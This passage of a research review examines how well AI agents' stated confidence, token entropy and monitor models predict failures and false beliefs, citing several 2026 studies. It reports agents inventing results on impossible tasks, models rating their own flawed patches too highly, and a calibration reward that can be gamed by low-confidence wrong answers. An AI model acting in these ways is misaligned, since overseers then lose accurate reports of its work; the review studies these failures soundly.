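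Even an AUROC of 0.85 could hide poor detection of false beliefs. Suppose 15% of failures come from false beliefs about the environment, and that the agent is more confident in every one of those runs than in any successful run. If it is less confident in every other failure than in any success, the AUROC is exactly 0.85. A developer using confidence to catch false beliefs would then miss all of them.

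### Intervening during a run or retrying afterwards

In the search tasks, low confidence early in a run was a poor predictor of failure. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, far above their 38% success rate. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at that point, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. When the same threshold was applied at the end, 95% of the runs it flagged had failed, but it caught only 46% of all failures. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

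Li and colleagues then tested two existing methods that act on stated confidence. One interrupts the agent when its confidence drops below 0.8 and makes it reflect and plan again. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 0.9, restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, up to a limit of ten attempts. Retrying gave more correct answers than interrupting for a similar number of steps, with two models and on all three search benchmarks.

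This advantage depends on being able to start again safely. A second web search does no harm, but an agent that restarts after making a payment may pay twice. Software could restore a database or file system before each attempt, but it cannot recall a sent email. Retrying also relies on the agent's doubt at the end of a run, so an agent that is sure a failed patch worked would not trigger a retry.

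Another model that reads the run can give an earlier warning than the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 monitor GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp for signs of trouble such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor.

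### Token entropy before and after training

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of token-level confidence. It studies a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the run would succeed. Hathidara compared the stated confidence with the mean token entropy of the same output, then trained the model to make better forecasts.

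The training rewards a stated confidence $c$ according to the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the confidence equals the true probability. If 20% of runs succeed, always writing 0.2 earns an average of 0.84, while always writing 0.5 earns 0.75. Every step of a run receives the same outcome label, because the aim is to predict how the run ends.

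In the first set of experiments, the model learned from recorded runs of its untrained version. Hathidara also checked how much of each score's success came from the step number and the length of the output, by removing the part of the score that a linear regression could predict from them. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the outcome of the run.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
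| **Before training** | | | |
| Token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, depth and length removed | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |
| Stated confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, depth and length removed | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Depth and length alone | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| **After training** | | | |
| Token entropy | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Stated confidence | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
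| Stated confidence, depth and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Depth and length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After the correction for depth and length, it kept most of its signal in ALFWorld and WebShop and about half in TextWorld. The untrained model's token probabilities therefore contained information about success that its stated confidence lacked.

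Some of this lead arose because the untrained model often failed to write a confidence in the required format, and Hathidara counted each missing number as 0.5. On the steps where the model did write one, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld, much closer to that of token entropy. The WebShop results are imprecise because the test data contained only 18 to 23 successful steps. In every environment, depth and length alone predicted success better than token entropy did.

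Training reversed the ranking of the two signals. Stated confidence became a better predictor of the outcome in every environment, while token entropy fell below chance in TextWorld and WebShop, where the trained model's token-level confidence was higher at steps from failed runs than at steps from successful ones. In ALFWorld, token entropy remained informative at 0.660, but its average value fell from 0.145 to 0.025.

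The reward may explain why. Half of it depended on reproducing the recorded action, even if the recorded run had failed, so the model could earn reward by becoming sure of actions that had led to failure. The test also used recorded runs, which means the trained model's entropy was used to predict the outcomes of runs that the untrained model had produced. The reversal might be weaker in the trained model's own runs, but Hathidara did not measure token scores in those.

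A developer who has tested a token score on one version of a model therefore can't assume it will work on the next. Further training may change how spread out the probabilities are without making the agent better at its task.

### Separating difficult tasks from failing attempts

Hathidara gives three reasons why a step in a successful run might have higher confidence than a step in a failed one. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the steps may come from different points in their runs. Only the second would help a developer tell whether something has just gone wrong.

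To separate them, Hathidara had the agent attempt each of 128 ALFWorld tasks several times in the live environment, then compared only certain steps. These are the AUROCs for the untrained agent.

| Steps compared | Stated confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| All steps of all runs | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| First three steps of all runs | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| All steps, same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
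| Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.500 |

The step number predicted the final outcome better than the agent's confidence did when all steps were counted, but it was useless within the first three. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of depth. With both effects removed, confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.633. These comparisons use only the 20 tasks in which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

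Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs with four versions of the confidence reward. AUROC for the first three steps of each run rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the most confident tenth of these steps, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

Training mostly taught the agent to recognize difficult tasks. Its AUROC before any feedback from the environment rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. But within the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, and no version improved reliably. A false belief about whether an action worked can only arise after the agent has acted, so a better forecast at the first step does not help detect one.

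Calibration improved much more, because the agent became less confident overall. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, while the agent's average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent could improve its calibration a great deal just by reporting low confidence.

Hathidara found some evidence of a gain within tasks in TextWorld. In tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training, AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole run. Hathidara could not tell whether the confidence reward caused the early gain or whether the model had simply become more reliable at writing a number. In the live WebShop environment, fewer than 2% of runs succeeded, too few for a comparison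 within tasks.

All these within-task tests used stated confidence. Nobody has reported the same test for token entropy, so token entropy's strong results before training may come largely from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. Even that test would not separate false beliefs from other causes of failure. One attempt may fail because the agent searches the wrong room, and another because it thinks it has put down a lamp it is still holding. To tell these failures apart, researchers would have to record what the agent believed at each step and compare it with the actual state of the house.

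## Asking agents about success and about the state of the environment

Token probabilities describe an agent's next output, so a developer who wants to know about a file could ask the agent in words. In most experiments, researchers ask the agent whether its work will succeed, which is different from asking about the state of the environment, such as "Is the timeout in the file now 60?" An agent can answer one question correctly and the other incorrectly. For example, if a patch fails but a deployment script makes the run succeed anyway, an agent that believes the patch worked can be right that the run will succeed and wrong about the file.

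### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent changes an existing project, and tests determine whether it succeeded. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. It made an estimate before the work, based on the task and the project. It also made estimates at three points during the work, based on the run so far, and afterwards, based on the project with the patch applied. It could read files but not run the tests.

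| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
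| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In one example, an agent had to fix an error in an authentication service. The estimated chance of success was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% once the patch was complete. A reviewer told to look for faults still gave 85%, but the patch failed.

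The rise from 72% to 78% is unusual, because estimates normally fell as the work went on. They fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three quarters of the way through, GPT's average estimate was much closer to its true success rate, but the AUROC of its estimates was only 0.53, barely above chance. Claude's average rose from 17% at that point to 61% for the finished patch, which suggests the estimates partly reflect how complete the work looks.

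All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. For one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. After reading the patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The patch was weak evidence about the setting's name because an agent built on the same model had written it.

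These results are much worse than those in the earlier search tasks, where stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run. The coding reviewers couldn't run the tests, which may explain part of the difference. The reviewers did about as poorly as the judge models that read customer-service transcripts.

### Asking the reviewer to look for faults

The fault-finding prompt told the reviewer to search for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points and improved calibration for all three models. GPT's estimates fell by about as much for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so the prompt did not help GPT tell them apart. A correction curve fitted to GPT's ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding prompt.

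For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, by 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude. These differences were not statistically significant, but one case shows how the prompt could help distinguish bad patches from good ones. A failed patch for the website Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields the software fetches, but the function that builds the output still left the field out. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch 85%, while the fault-finding reviewer noticed the omission and gave it 25%.

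The function was in the project all along, so either reviewer could have found the fault. The search averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review.

### Rating one's own work in the same conversation

The answer can also depend on where in the conversation the developer asks the question. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated the same action in different contexts. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote the action and the rating in a single response.

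On programming tasks, ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in the same response. The ratings rose most for incorrect patches. In another test, one of these arrangements made a model five times as likely to approve patches that contained security flaws.

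Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. When models rated another model's code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the code appeared in the rater's own turn. A developer who tests a monitor on other models' work could therefore miss the bias. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

Asking in a new conversation helps, but it does not remove overconfidence. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident even though they were separate from the agents that wrote the patches. Models' preference for their own work doesn't explain this. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT's patches than to Gemini's patches (74% against 51% from GPT, and 91% against 72% from Gemini).

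### Search results and program errors

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compares a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. It reports the model's average confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, so changes in which questions it could answer do not affect the comparison.

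| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (several linked facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. The researchers attribute this to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine normally returns results whether or not they answer the question, so a search can fail without any warning. Code can also fail this way when a program runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

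The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tool, because agents used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Even the lowest average in the table, 0.859, is very high for answers that were all wrong.

The researchers then trained search agents to state better confidence. One existing reward for an answer with confidence $q$ is

$$r = Y - (q - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, but so does a right answer with zero confidence. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers and admitting that it has no confidence in them. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

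The researchers' own reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5%, the calibration error was 0.303, and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. Training can therefore improve stated confidence without making the agent less accurate, at least for short answers that researchers can check.

### Confidence over a chain of steps

An agent's confidence that every step so far is correct should normally fall as a run gets longer. It should never exceed the agent's confidence in the least certain step, regardless of how the steps are related.

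Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems without tools, and the question contained everything they needed, so these were not agent tasks. After each step, the models rated their confidence in that step and, separately, in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution.

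At the first error, the models' average confidence in the whole solution was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the other three models. The two confidences were almost identical on average, so the models weren't adding up the risk over the steps.

Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence in the whole solution distinguished steps before the first error from later ones with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561. When all positions were pooled, the step number alone scored 0.69 to 0.74, because solutions that have gone wrong stay wrong. The same depth confound affects agents' runs.

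The models did respond to low confidence when someone else supplied it. Theron cut solutions off at the first error, replaced both confidences with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The lower number increased the share of correct final answers for every model, for example from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. The number contained no information about the error, so these models could correct some mistakes that their own confidence had not reflected.

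False doubt does harm, however. When the prompt also told Llama to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%, the low number increased correct answers after an error by 15.9 points. After a correct step, it reduced them by 22.8 points. A monitor that inserts doubt is therefore worth using only if the share of its warnings that are right exceeds

$$\frac{22.8}{15.9 + 22.8} = 0.59.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B the threshold was only 0.28, and for Mistral-7B it was 0.81.

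### A written list of beliefs

*Agent-BRACE* uses a belief model to keep a list of claims about the state of the environment: the agent's location, the exits, the objects, what the agent is carrying and its progress. After each action, this model receives the goal, its previous list and the new observation, and writes a new list, which is not allowed to contain plans. The model that acts receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the rest of the history.

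Every claim carries a degree of certainty, and the prompt defines seven.

| Certainty | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | It follows from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | The agent has not visited the place but has some reason to believe it |
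| Unlikely | The agent has visited nearby rooms and found no support |
| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| Unknown | There is no evidence |

Suppose the agent sees a key on the kitchen table. The list records this claim as "confirmed", then downgrades it to "almost certain" when the agent walks into the hall. If the agent returns and finds the table empty, the model must replace the claim at once, because the rules forbid keeping a belief that conflicts with a direct observation. An agent that follows these rules can't keep searching drawers for a knife it has just seen on the table, as agents with belief inertia do.

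The researchers trained both models together on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. With the list, agents built on Qwen2.5-3B completed 72.8% of games on average, compared with 58.3% for an agent trained to choose actions without it. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%, although the agent with the list did worse on cooking games (69.0% against 75.5%). On ALFWorld, the simulated house, the agent with the list completed 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9% for the agent without it.

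The degrees of certainty seem to help. When the model could only use "confirmed" and "unknown", the average fell from 79.3% to 65.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. But some of the advantage came from first training the belief model on lists written by GPT-5.4 mini and from including examples from the games in its prompt. Without either, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 69.3% of games, fewer than the agent without a list.

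The researchers also had another language model compare the claims with the actual state of the game. At least 95% of the claims marked "confirmed" were true, as were at least 91% of those marked "almost certain".

The researchers converted each label into a probability and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. The researchers describe this as better than chance, but a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would do better, with a score of 0.25. The conversion partly explains the poor score because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero. More than half of the claims with that label were true, and each of those received close to the maximum penalty.

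### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

A single confidence number can be low because the next action is difficult or because the user left something out of the request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents separately rate their confidence that the action will make progress and their uncertainty about the request at each step. An uncertainty of 0 means the request is fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

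The tests used versions of ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop in which half of the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product. Matsnev scored the agents' decisions to ask by F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary (precision, $P$) with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question (recall, $R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Averaged over five models, F1 on ALFWorld was 0.68 with two numbers and 0.39 with one. On WebShop it was 0.46 and 0.18. However, an agent that asked about every request would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The two-number method about matched that on ALFWorld and scored well below it on WebShop. Accuracy is more informative because it also counts the times the agent was right not to ask. The method's accuracy was 68% on ALFWorld and 49% on WebShop, compared with 50% for an agent that always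 asks.

The new prompt also urged agents to look carefully for missing details, so asking for two separate numbers may not account for the whole gain. The extra questions slightly lowered task completion across all benchmarks, from 28.6% with one number to 27.0% with two. GPT-5.1, the model examined most closely, remained overconfident about its actions with either prompt.

The failed patch would not show up in either number. The request to change a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds is fully specified, so the agent's uncertainty about it should be near zero. The agent believes the file has changed, so running the tests looks like progress and its confidence in that action should be high. A developer would also have to ask the agent about the state of the file.

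### Stated feasibility and behaviour

Even when an agent answers correctly, it may not act on its answer. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave a GPT-5.5 agent command-line and retail tasks that it could not properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The correct response was to stop and report the obstacle. The study also included the original, feasible tasks to detect agents that gave up too readily.

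The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks but responded correctly in only 26. To count as correct, it also had to avoid inventing a result, use a prescribed procedure for abandoning the task and give the right reason, so not all of the gap comes from agents that knew about a problem and carried on anyway.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked the agent for the probability that a task was feasible, then compared its answers with its behaviour. They had run two automated searches to revise the prompts and control software around the model. One rewarded only correct refusals, and the other also rewarded completing feasible tasks. The figures below are for 64 new retail tasks, half of them feasible.

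| Version of the agent | AUROC of stated feasibility | Feasible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for correct refusals | 0.858 | 9 of 32 |
| Selected for refusals and completed tasks | 0.825 | 19 of 32 |

The two versions judged feasibility about equally well, but one completed twice as many feasible tasks. No one could have predicted this difference from their answers alone. By this measure, the same model had much the same beliefs in both versions, and the surrounding software affected how it acted on them.

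The hardest tasks were those in which the obstacle appeared only after the agent began to work, such as an order that turned out to belong to someone else. Among the retail tasks used for selection, even the version selected for both goals correctly abandoned only 24% of those with late obstacles, compared with 67% to 68% of those whose obstacle was visible earlier. No version succeeded on any of 11 new retail tasks with late obstacles. Asking the agent at the start of such a task is too early, because it has not yet seen the evidence.

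### What a question about the state can reveal

An agent's answer about its environment, like any confidence score, can reveal evidence the agent has ignored, but it can't distinguish between two states that have produced the same history.

In the file-edit example, suppose that an agent makes 1,000 edits and 400 fail. As before, the tool prints "Done" after all 600 successes and after 200 of the failures. In 100 of those 200 failures, it also prints a warning above "Done", which it never does after a success. An agent that reads only the last word treats all 800 edits marked "Done" as successful. If it reads the whole output to answer a question, it can find the 100 failures with a warning.

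The other 100 failures look exactly like the 600 successes, so the best the agent can do is give each of these 700 edits a 14% chance of failure (100 in 700). Over all 800 edits, the best possible answers would rank the failures with a warning above every success and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.75 however the question is worded. To find the 100 failures without a warning, the agent would have to open the files.

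A written list can make it easier to decide which files to open. After the tool returns "Done", a careful agent would list the tool's message as confirmed and the new timeout as only probable, because it has not seen the file. The control software could then require the agent to read the file before restarting a service that depends on the timeout. If the agent instead lists the timeout as confirmed because of the message, the list contains the same false belief as before, now marked with the highest degree of certainty.

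Beliefs can also become false after a correct observation. Suppose the agent reads the file and sees 60, but at each later step there is a 1% chance that another program changes the setting. The probability that it is still 60 is 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.61 after 50. The Bayesian update used by Kaelbling and colleagues includes this loss of certainty, but under the written rules of *Agent-BRACE*, an observation stays "almost certain" until something contradicts it.

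Training could teach a model to lower its certainty sooner, because the researchers reward claims that match the true state of the game. But the model would learn only how often such changes happen, not whether one had happened this time.

Asking an agent to reconsider may help if the agent then checks its environment again. After a retail agent judged whether a task was feasible, Chen and colleagues gave it one neutral request to reconsider. It corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. The agent could gather new evidence before it answered, so the experiment does not separate the effect of rethinking from the effect of checking.
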